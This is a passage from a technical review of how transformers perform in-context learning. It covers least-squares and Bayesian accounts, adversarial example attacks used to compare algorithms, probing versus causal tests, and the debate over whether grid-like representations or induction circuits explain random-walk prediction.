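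Two of their other results are weaker evidence. They got similar failures when they restricted $w$ rather than the inputs. But if every $w$ in training lies in one subspace, the best strategy is to assume the next one does too, and any learner that assumes this will fail when the new $w$ lies outside the subspace. They also stress that least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate even on familiar prompts. But on noise-free data, least squares makes no error beyond rounding, so even a very good approximation will look bad by comparison.

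Hill and colleagues also looked at the residual stream just before the output. For familiar prompts, the vectors varied mostly along the same two directions, but for unfamiliar prompts these directions changed from prompt to prompt. A simple statistical check based on this pattern accepted 94% of familiar prompts and 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. The pattern also predicted the size of the error, so researchers might use it to detect when such a network's outputs are unreliable.

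### Attacks as a comparison

Random changes to a prompt may miss the inputs on which two methods differ most. Anwar and colleagues searched for such inputs. Their "hijacking attacks" alter one or more examples to force a particular wrong prediction. If two methods compute the same function, an attack designed for one should produce the same wrong prediction in the other.

For instance, one gradient step on the two-point example predicts 2.4 for a query of 3. An attacker can raise this prediction to 10 by changing the second label from 3 to about 15.67. The same change also misleads least squares, which then predicts 20, so a network that predicted 20 would not be taking one gradient step.

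Anwar and colleagues proved that an attacker can force a trained layer of linear attention to make almost any prediction by changing a single example. They applied these attacks to GPT-2-style transformers of various depths, with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. The predictions became much worse but did not move to the attacker's target, so these transformers were not taking a single gradient step. The experiment did not cover gradient descent with many steps.

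Attacks also transferred poorly between transformers and least squares. Attacks designed for least squares had similar effects on some transformers but not on others. Attacks designed for transformers produced much larger disagreements between the two, which suggests that the transformers have weaknesses beyond those of least squares.

Anwar and colleagues compared transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. An attack on one network usually worked on another if they had three or six layers. It usually didn't work between larger networks, although these were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts. We therefore shouldn't expect a single algorithm to describe exactly what all such transformers learn, at least on unusual prompts. The researchers note that their evidence isn't mechanistic and that the networks might run the same algorithm with different parameters.

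### An approximate algorithm with a limited range

All these failures count against the claim that a network computes the same function as least squares everywhere. Someone who believes the network runs a known algorithm can reply that it runs an approximate version, accurate only on the range of inputs seen in training. Fu and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that training puts little pressure on the last layers to implement the algorithm precisely, because the error is already very small. Training also doesn't reward accuracy on inputs that never occur in it.

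A small example shows that the reply is coherent. Suppose a network computes $\sum x_i y_i$ and $S = \sum x_i^2$ correctly and multiplies the first by an estimate of $1/S$. It gets this estimate from a straight line that is exact at $S = 4$ and $S = 6$:

$$\frac1S \approx 0.25 - \frac{S-4}{24}$$

For the original data, $S = 5$ and the network gets $w = 1.667$, close to the correct 1.6. If we multiply the inputs by 3, $S$ becomes 45 and the network gets $w = -35$, but the correct value is 0.533. The network follows the steps of the closed-form solution in both cases. Someone who saw only the second answer would conclude that the network's method had nothing to do with least squares.

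The reply also explains the attacks that don't transfer between networks, since two networks could approximate $1/S$ equally well where the training data lie but differ greatly elsewhere.

On its own, though, this reply could excuse almost any failure of almost any algorithm. To be testable, it has to specify which step is approximate and over what range. The network in the example should fail when the inputs grow but not when $w$ does, because its only approximate step depends on the inputs alone. The results of Garg and colleagues roughly fit this prediction, since tripling the inputs hurt accuracy about twenty times as much as tripling $w$. The results of Liu and colleagues contradict it, since a tenfold increase in $w$ ruined their network's accuracy. In that network, at least one step that involves the labels must also be approximate, probably multiplication. A defender of the algorithmic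 account would then have to find that step in the network.

### Division by layer normalisation

Two papers from 2026 go further in this direction by proposing a specific way to carry out the hardest step of the closed-form solution, which is division. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, published in July, considers regression with one input variable and an intercept. The least-squares prediction for a query $u$ is

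$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the inputs and labels, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the labels. Linear attention can compute the averages, $V$ and $C$, but it can't divide.

Layer normalisation can, because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its own entries. Hagiwara takes this idea from Akyürek and colleagues and builds a two-layer network around it, with only four numbers in the residual stream at each position. Suppose that $V = 2$ and $C = 6$, so the slope should be 3. For a query one unit above the average, the second attention layer produces a vector such as

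$$(2,\ 0.006,\ -0.006,\ -2)$$

The two large entries are there to fix the standard deviation at almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, or 1.414. After normalisation, the second entry is 0.00424, which is a known constant times $C/V = 3$. The output layer multiplies this entry by another constant to recover the slope.

To test whether training produces this solution, Hagiwara trained ten networks of the same size on prompts with 50 examples, with a penalty that pushes unneeded input and output weights towards zero. The training target was the least-squares prediction itself, so the networks' outputs were expected to match it, and the only open question was how the networks computed them. If a network divides by $V$ in the proposed way, one over the standard deviation in its second normalisation should rise and fall with $1/V$ across prompts.

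The correlation between these quantities was above 0.9 in two of the ten networks and ranged from about zero to 0.73 in the others. Accuracy did not reliably indicate which method a network used. Two networks had almost the same error, 0.00072 and 0.00074, but correlations of 0.91 and 0.10, and the most accurate of the ten had a correlation of 0.51. Hagiwara examined one of the two networks with a high correlation and found that a single position in the last layer supplied most of its prediction, in roughly the form of the equation above. The rest came from elsewhere in the network, and Hagiwara concludes that other mechanisms also contribute.

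The July construction is accurate only for long prompts, because the query is mixed into the averages. A sequel, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026), removes this limitation by masking the query while the network computes the averages. The trained networks became more accurate, but again only two of ten had a correlation above 0.9. This time the most accurate network was one of the two, and the terms of the least-squares formula accounted for almost all the variation in its output. The network spread the formula over two groups of positions, each of which also contributed terms that are not in the formula. These extra terms cancelled when the network added the two groups. Hagiwara regards this as the proposed solution in a different form, since a transformer can represent the same computation in many ways.

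The errors alone could not have shown which method the networks use, because four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size had an average error of 0.000061, against 0.000058 for the best network. Hagiwara argues that two layers are probably too few for that many steps. Gradient descent and division by $V$ are hard to tell apart partly because, with 50 inputs from a standard normal distribution, $V$ is usually between 0.6 and 1.4, and a few multiplications can approximate a division over such a narrow range. Prompts with a wider spread of inputs would distinguish the two methods better. Researchers could also intervene in the two networks with high correlations. If these networks divide by $V$ through layer normalisation, doubling the standard deviation used in the second layer should halve the slope of the fitted line.

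## Why accurate prediction alone produces an equivalence

Hagiwara's networks computed their answers in different ways but made nearly the same predictions. We should expect this whenever the training objective has a single best prediction for each prompt. Every network that trains well produces an output close to that prediction, so its output is also close to that of any textbook procedure that computes it.

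### Two coins

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. Each training sequence consists of repeated flips of one coin from the bag, and a network has to forecast every flip from the ones before it. After two heads, the coin is probably the 80% one, which gives two heads with probability 0.64, against 0.04 for the other. Bayes' rule gives it a weight of 0.64/0.68 = 0.941, and the forecast of heads is

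$$0.941 \times 0.8 + 0.059 \times 0.2 = 0.765$$

This is the posterior predictive, the forecast that averages over all hypotheses, weighted by their probability given the examples.

Training pushes the network towards the same number. The penalty for each flip is the negative logarithm used in pretraining, known as the log loss. Among all training sequences that begin with two heads, 76.5% continue with a third. A network that forecasts heads with probability $q$ at this point therefore pays, on average,

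$$-0.765\log_2 q - 0.235\log_2(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.765$, where it equals 0.787 bits. A forecast of 0.5 costs 1 bit.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, write the general result as

$$\text{loss}(Q) = \text{loss}(Q_B) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D(Q_B \,\|\, Q)\bigr]$$

Here $Q$ is any predictor and $Q_B$ is the posterior predictive. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two forecasts are and is zero only if they are identical. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) proves that the posterior predictive is also the best forecast for cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a local rule.

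The equation contains only forecasts, so it places no restriction on how a network computes them. For the two coins, each head multiplies the odds of the 80% coin by four and each tail divides them by four. The forecast therefore depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails:

| Flips so far | Weight of the 80% coin | Heads minus tails | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
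| Heads | 0.8 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Heads, heads | 0.941 | 2 | 0.765 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.8 | 1 | 0.68 |

One network could track the values in the second column, updating them by Bayes' rule after each flip. Another could count heads and tails and look up the forecast in a stored table, without representing the probability of either coin. Both would return 0.765 after two heads and have the lowest possible loss. In Marr's terms, the argument specifies the problem and its ideal solution, but not the algorithm.

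Feder and Urbanke trained one two-layer transformer on these two coins and another on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. They then tested both on new sequences from the two coins. Over 256 flips, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The losses of the two exact Bayesian forecasts differ by 2.290 bits, so the first network had evidently learned that only two biases occur. But Feder and Urbanke caution that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". They suggest that attention collects counts and the feedforward layers learn to convert them into a forecast, which would be closer to the lookup table.

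Training pushes a network towards the optimum less strongly as the network gets closer to it, as Fu and colleagues suggested for the last layers of their regression network. For example, if every bias were equally likely, the correct probability of heads after two heads would be 0.75. A network that used 0.75 for the two coins would lose less than a thousandth of a bit on that flip compared with the best forecast.

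Regression networks usually train on squared error instead of log loss, so the best prediction is the posterior mean, the average answer over all hypotheses. When $w$ is standard normal and the noise is normal, this is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance. This explains why the best-matching penalty rose with the noise in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments.

### Inferring a concept from a prompt

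With the coins, test sequences look just like training sequences, but prompts with examples look quite unlike the documents that language models train on. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) ask how Bayesian prediction could work despite this mismatch.

They assume that each document has a latent concept, a hidden variable that determines how the text tends to continue. A biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred this concept should continue with "Polish", as GPT-3 does. The forecast has the same form as the one for the coins:

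$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

In the formal version, each concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random and produces a token at each step.

Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples make the whole prompt improbable and could count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still becomes the most probable if each example provides more evidence for it than each join can provide against it. Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by a factor of 4, and each join favours the rival by at most a factor of 2. After ten examples, the odds have shifted towards the right concept by a factor of at least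 $2^{10}$, or 1,024. As the number of examples grows, the model's error rate approaches the lowest possible.

The theory assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly, so it does not depend on the network's architecture. The experiments support this choice, because both transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks) learned in context when trained on a small artificial dataset built from such concepts. An account based on attention heads could not explain both results, since LSTMs have none. The ability also depended on the training text having this structure.

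Xie and colleagues point out that one of their findings doesn't follow from the theory. Larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones even when their pretraining loss was the same. A likely reason is that prompts of this kind are so rare in the training text that two models can differ on them without noticeably differing in average loss. If so, the argument from the best predictor is weakest for the prompts it was meant to explain.

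### Mixtures of tasks

*In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2024) tested the Bayesian account on tasks where the researchers could compute the ideal prediction. In one task, the first of the ten entries of $w$ was 3 in half of the prompts and −3 in the other half, and the remaining entries were standard normal. The ideal prediction is a weighted average of the best predictions for the two kinds of prompt, and the weights change as more examples are added.

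The trained transformer's errors were almost the same as those of this average. Panwar and colleagues also calculated the $w$ that the network effectively used, and it was nearly identical to the Bayesian estimate for every number of examples. They call these values "probed" weights, but they calculated them from the network's predictions, not its activations.

In the Bayesian formula, recognising a task and solving it happen together, so Panwar and colleagues see no need for a separate recognition step. They therefore argue against the popular explanation that networks handle mixed tasks by first recognising the task and then solving it. For the same reason, they say there is no need for the algorithm selection that Bai and colleagues proposed.

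The results count against a network that commits to one half immediately, because its predictions would differ from the average while the evidence was still ambiguous. However, a network could first compute the two weights, then solve both regressions separately and average the answers. The experiment can't rule out this network, because it produces the same outputs even though it recognises the task in a separate step.

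Panwar and colleagues also used the Bayesian account to explain why a network might favor the smoothest of several curves that fit the examples in a prompt. They trained transformers on functions made of sine and cosine waves, where lower frequencies produce smoother curves. The networks favored low frequencies when these dominated the training data, but showed no such bias when all frequencies were equally common. The researchers could therefore trace the bias to the training data without examining the networks' circuits.

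### When networks miss the optimum

A network trains on a finite set of tasks, and the best predictor for that set assigns probability only to those tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests whether transformers learn this predictor. The experiments used eight-dimensional regression with noise of variance 0.25, and varied the number of different vectors $w$ in the training data.

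They compared each network with two Bayesian predictors. The first averages only the vectors from training, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. The second is ridge regression, which is best if $w$ is drawn from a normal distribution. With one-dimensional inputs, we can compute both for the two points used earlier, $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$. If training had contained only $w = 1$ and $w = 2$, their total squared errors on these points would be 2 and 1, so the first predictor would give them weights of 0.12 and 0.88 and estimate $w$ as 1.88. Ridge regression gives $8/(5 + 0.25) = 1.52$.

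With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformers behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new vectors. With more, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new vectors than the first predictor, although this left their training error higher than it could have been. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, training on more data brought them even closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution can't fully explain in-context learning.

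This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the argument, which implies that a network will approach the best predictor for its actual training data. The argument still explains part of the result, because ridge regression is also a posterior predictive, but with a broader prior (the probabilities assigned to hypotheses before seeing the prompt).

The result also blurs the common distinction between selecting a function known from pretraining and learning a new one, because a Bayesian formula can describe both. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls these "skill recognition" and "skill learning", and associates Bayesian inference with skill recognition. If the prior is limited to a list of known vectors, the formula selects among them. If the prior is continuous, the formula can estimate a vector that never occurred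 in training.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to explain why a network ends up with one predictor or the other. They trained transformers on linear regression, a classification task, and predicting which type of ball will come out of an urn next. In all three, the networks' predictions were generally close to those of one of the two predictors. They call these the memorising predictor, which covers only the tasks from training, and the generalising predictor, which covers any task from the underlying distribution.

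They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two. The weights depend on training through

$$\log\frac{\text{weight of memorising}}{\text{weight of generalising}} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

$N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is. $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity, estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data and raising the compressed size to a power $\beta$. Early in training the penalty is larger than the first term, and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the first term can exceed the penalty, and the network starts to memorise. When the two weights are equal, the prediction for the two-point example uses $w = (1.88 + 1.52)/2 = 1.70$.

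In each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the outputs of some networks. They then predicted the outputs of other networks trained on different numbers of tasks or for different lengths of time. They never used the networks' weights. For linear regression, their model explained 97% of the variance on average, and it did about as well in the other two settings.

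They also dispute a finding by Raventós and colleagues. In their urn experiments, networks with many training tasks still moved slowly towards memorising, although the earlier account implies that they should only have become more like the generalising predictor. They also consider "non-Bayesian" the wrong description, since a learner with a prior preference for simple predictors might rationally choose the generalising one. This is a reasonable answer, but it allows more behaviour to count as Bayesian. Unless researchers have independent grounds for the prior, they can choose one that fits the behaviour it has to explain.

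### Testing pretrained language models

A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, any set of forecasts that treats the order of the data as irrelevant has the form of a posterior predictive for some prior. A model that makes such forecasts, like the lookup table for the coins, is therefore Bayesian in form, whatever it computes internally.

Pretrained language models could fail even this minimal test, and Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked whether they do. They used the martingale property, which says that a model can't change its forecast, on average, by making up more data. After two heads, the Bayesian forecast for the two coins is 0.765. If we let the predictor generate the next flip itself, it gets heads with probability 0.765 and moves to a forecast of 0.791, or tails with probability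 0.235 and moves to 0.68. The average is

$$0.765 \times 0.791 + 0.235 \times 0.68 = 0.765$$

A model that drifted upwards would be treating its own invented flips as evidence.

Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 50 coin flips and had them generate 25 or 100 more. Over 25 flips, most of the results were consistent with the martingale property, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, violations were more common. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

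Their results are good evidence against the hypothesis as they define it, that the models treat such data as having no meaningful order. They are weaker evidence against the general argument from training, for two reasons. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained further after pretraining, so predicting text was not their only objective. Falck and colleagues suggest that this may explain why both did worse than the largest GPT-3 model. Second, the best predictor for internet text need not be the best predictor for a coin with a fixed probability of heads, because order matters in most text and the probabilities behind a series of outcomes may well change partway through.

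*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits this second reason. The researchers gave open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that landed heads 25% of the time. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior and assumed a single coin would, on average, put the chance of heads at about 58% after 25 flips of the second coin. A version of Bayesian updating that gradually discounts old flips fitted the models' forecasts better, in some cases almost perfectly. The models also started with a bias towards heads. Gupta and colleagues say they don't claim the models themselves are Bayesian, only that their forecasts behave that way.

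*BayesBench* (2026) also used series of 100 flips, but its results were less favourable. Language models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved towards 0 or 100% when the Bayesian forecast was still far from either. For pretrained models, then, the equivalence is approximate at best, and better prediction of text has not removed the errors.

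### Other reasons equivalences are common

The choice of task also favours equivalences. Of the twelve groups of representative studies that Mao and colleagues list, seven use linear regression, where the ideal answer is known. They add that most work of this kind uses transformers with fewer than six layers, trained from scratch. When a task has a known solution, a network that learns it well will match a known method.

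The candidate algorithms come from textbooks, and many textbook methods were designed to reach the same optimum. Suppose a network's predictions have a root-mean-square distance of 0.02 from the best possible predictions, and an algorithm's have a distance of 0.03. The distance between the network's predictions and the algorithm's is then at most 0.05, even if the two have no intermediate step in common. A close match between two accurate predictors is therefore almost guaranteed, so the match alone is hardly any evidence about the steps the network uses.

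Most studies compare average errors or average differences in prediction on prompts like those in training. On such prompts, a network's average divergence from the Bayesian forecast equals its remaining excess training loss, by Feder and Urbanke's equation. A small divergence therefore shows that training went well, which researchers could have learned from the loss.

Finally, loose use of "implements" and similar words makes a match in outputs look like a mechanism. In their abstract, Panwar and colleagues write that transformers "mimic the Bayesian predictor", but in their list of contributions they write that transformers "perform Bayesian inference". Raventós and colleagues refer to the algorithm a transformer implements and to an "algorithmic phase transition", although they compare only outputs and say that they are not studying the mechanism. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context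 learning in transformers* (2026) calls four algorithms "specific implementations of the Bayes-optimal predictor" and distinguishes them by their prior and by the statistic of the sequence that they use. Several circuits could still fit each of these definitions.

### What an equivalence can predict

Once researchers know which predictor a network matches, they can often work out its errors in advance. Feder and Urbanke did this for transformers trained on sequences in which every token stands for a pair of values, each following its own random process. They then scrambled the tokens' labels, so the two values were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor that expects independent values can't fully adapt to this, however long the sequence gets. For one version of the test, they used their formula to calculate a permanent extra loss of 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact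 Bayesian predictor was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309.

This kind of prediction also sets limits. No network of any size or design can average a loss below 0.787 bits on the flip after two heads, so it is pointless to look for a circuit that does. It can also show what the training data must contain. To make a regression network handle new vectors $w$, Raventós and colleagues needed more distinct vectors in training, because training longer on the same small set made the network worse on new ones.

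The account of Wurgaft and colleagues is the strongest case, because it predicts how behaviour changes during training as well as where it ends up. Setting the two weights equal gives the time at which a network switches from generalising to memorising:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With more training tasks, the memorising predictor becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the fraction grows. Because the exponent is greater than one, the switching time grows faster than the fraction. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the switching time would rise more than proportionally with the number of tasks. They observed this in their networks, although the last two switches departed from the predicted curve. They also correctly predicted that behaviour would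 change fastest around the switch.

An account of one circuit would probably not have led to these predictions. Earlier work had linked the loss of generalisation in a classification task to the declining role of induction heads. But Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same switch on the urn task in a one-layer network that never forms induction heads. Their trade-off between loss and complexity covers both cases.

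They also state clearly that the account leaves things out, including how a network weights the two predictors when it reads a prompt. In the two-point example, a network halfway through the switch would use $w = 1.70$. It could compute both 1.88 and 1.52 and average them. Disabling the memorising part should then move the estimate to 1.52. Or it could reach 1.70 by a single calculation in which neither number appears, and it would then have no memorising part to disable.

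## Information a model holds but does not use

One way to distinguish these two networks would be to look inside them for the numbers 1.88 and 1.52. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple model that they fit to predict a quantity from activations recorded at one position and layer on many prompts. If the probe also predicts the quantity on new prompts, the quantity is decodable there. For numbers, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variation that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

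A probe can score well on a quantity that the network doesn't use. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may detect something correlated with its target (word frequency, for instance, is a clue to part of speech), and that a very flexible probe can score well by fitting noise.

Even a network with random weights can make a quantity decodable. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1. Their product is not a linear function of $a$ and $b$, so a linear probe can't read it from the raw inputs. Now suppose that one neuron's random starting weights happen to make it output $h = \max(0,\ a + 0.5b - 0.8)$. For all four possible inputs,

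$$ab = 2h - 0.4a$$

A linear probe with access to $h$ and $a$ therefore reads the product perfectly, although nobody trained the network to multiply. A wide layer has hundreds of such neurons, and a linear probe can combine them to read many quantities.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that trained networks also keep information that does not help with their task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so tense could not help. A probe on the simplest network still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the network started with. In a separate comparison, replacing them with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from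 83.7% to 60.1%. Guessing would give 50%.

A more direct test is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model, in *Amnesic Probing*. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's word predictions depended on it. The removal has to take out all of the property and leave unrelated information alone, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes.

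Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. Swapping activations in the middle layers changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the last layer, probes recovered the count easily from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations had no effect on the answer.

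### Digits in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, provide an unusually clear example because the formula for their task specifies the intermediate values in advance. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from the right starting at 0. The network has to return that digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

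For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313. Dividing 500 by $7^2 = 49$ gives about 10.2, which rounds down to 10. Dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, which is the digit at position 2.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers that differed in their random starting weights. On combinations of number and base that were not in the training data, their average accuracy was 99.83%. Linear probes then found every step of the formula:

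| Quantity | Best $R^2$ from activations | $R^2$ from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The first three quantities were most decodable in the early layers, at the position of the digit $D$, and the answer was most decodable in the late layers, at the positions that produce the output. Many of these quantities were already quite decodable before training, even though this pattern looks like a network working through the formula. For the two quotients, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and a perfect score.

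If the network follows the formula in this way, attention should carry the quotient from $D$'s position to the output positions. Darade and Thorat blocked that attention in every layer, and accuracy fell to 32%, so the output positions do depend on something from $D$'s position. They depend on it in the early layers, since blocking attention in only the first two lowered accuracy to 73%, while blocking it in the last six left accuracy at 99.75%.

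To find out what the output positions read, Darade and Thorat used activation patching. They replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from $D$'s position with those from another prompt, the donor, and left the rest of the network's processing alone. In our example, the donor could be a prompt for the same digit of 600 in base 7, where the quotient is 12 instead of 10 and the answer is 5 instead of 3. If the output positions read the quotient from $D$'s position, the model's answer should change to 5.

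When the donor differed only in $N$, or only in $B$, the networks gave their original answer every time. When it differed only in $D$, 99.84% of answers switched to the donor's. This route therefore carries information about which digit to return to the output positions, but the quotient that the probes found there does not affect the answer through it.

A search for a smaller circuit found that the networks still reached 93.4% accuracy with only about 20% of the candidate attention connections. In these circuits, information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ travelled to the output positions mostly by separate routes, which is consistent with the earlier result. Darade and Thorat claim only that the route they tested doesn't carry the quotient. They did not work out how the output positions combine $N$, $B$ and $D$, so the networks might still compute it there.

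They also suggest that the unused quotients might exist because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Processing that is useful at the output positions may therefore also happen at $D$'s position, where nothing uses the result.

This task doesn't involve learning from examples in the prompt, since the prompt contains no solved problems and the networks learned the rule during training. But one could make the same mistake about the regression networks described earlier, where Akyürek and colleagues' probes found the quantities needed for least squares in an equally suggestive order.

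### A grid in the activations

Some researchers study the arrangement of many activations instead of looking for a single quantity. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found an arrangement that arises from the prompt alone.

Sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", were placed at random on a 4×4 grid. The prompt was a random walk on this grid, so each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. Llama-3.1-8B was given only the sequence of words and had to predict the next one. Its accuracy was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

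For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the model's recent activations. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to plot the 16 averages in two dimensions. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. They also measured the match with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

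where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and Park and colleagues concluded that there is a reorganisation "that allows the model to perform well" on the task.

The timing is weak evidence for this, because two effects of the same cause can also appear one after the other. Park and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies neighbours from earlier in the walk. They rejected it because the accuracy curve didn't match the curve expected from a model that copies perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. But a copying circuit that improves with repetition could produce a different curve.

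In an appendix, they also intervened on the activations, changing the current word's coordinates along the first two principal components to those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. They describe this as evidence that the components play "some" causal role, not as a full explanation. The effect could also have a simpler cause, because if the new coordinates make later layers treat "apple" as "sand", the model will predict neighbours of "sand" even if it finds them by copying.

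### The induction-circuit reply

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that copying is the explanation. In a random walk on the grid, any word that followed "apple" earlier is a neighbour of "apple". An induction circuit predicts whatever followed the current token earlier in the text, so it gives valid answers without a map of the grid.

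To test this, Arditi used repeated random tokens to rank the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behaved like the circuit's two parts, the previous-token heads and the induction heads that do the copying. Arditi then set the outputs of selected heads to zero:

| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
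| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |

The third row is the most informative because the model lost most of its accuracy while the grid remained, which shows that the grid is not enough for good predictions. The experiment does not show whether the grid is necessary, because no condition removed it while preserving accuracy. Induction heads might even be the components that read the grid.

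Arditi also explains where the grid could come from. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's activation therefore contains a mixture of its neighbours. Arditi's toy model starts with a random vector $e_i$ for each word and mixes once:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)} e_j$$

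where $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of word $i$'s neighbours. Before mixing, a plot of the 16 vectors shows no structure. Afterwards, it shows the grid.

The calculation is easiest on a ring of ten words, where each word has two neighbours. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so we can treat the words' vectors as exactly perpendicular. We also give each one length one. Before mixing, the squared distance between any two is 2. After mixing, it is 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two steps apart and 3 for words further apart. The distances now reflect the ring, even though no step of the calculation uses it to predict anything.

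Individual activations in Llama also fit this account. For instance, when "math" followed "plane", the activation tended to lie between the average activations for the two words.

Arditi lists several limits. The toy model adds the preceding word's vector unchanged, whereas a real head first multiplies it by matrices that discard much of the information. The toy model also mixes only once, while Llama has 32 layers. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words. The experiments also cover only one task, which can be solved by copying.

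### Removing or changing the geometry

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, ran the missing test by removing the geometry and leaving the heads in place. Ransome used ten runs with the same words in the same arrangement to find three directions that contained most of the grid structure, then deleted those directions from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions instead gave 89.7%. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the model makes its predictions, though not all of it.

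This result shows that the model makes some use of these directions, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the grid. On Arditi's account, the directions contain a record of the preceding word, which an induction head needs to find the right place to copy from. Deleting the directions would then damage the copying circuit even if the grid-like arrangement of the averages had no function.

Ransome considered this and also removed attention heads, in the same order as Arditi's previous-token heads as far as the results indicate. Removing the top two and the three directions together hurt accuracy more than removing either alone. However, the remaining previous-token heads could still have been writing to those directions. With 32 heads removed, accuracy was 28%, and deleting the directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. (Ransome reports that removing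 induction heads destroyed the grid in Arditi's experiment, which is wrong, but Ransome's own results don't depend on this.)

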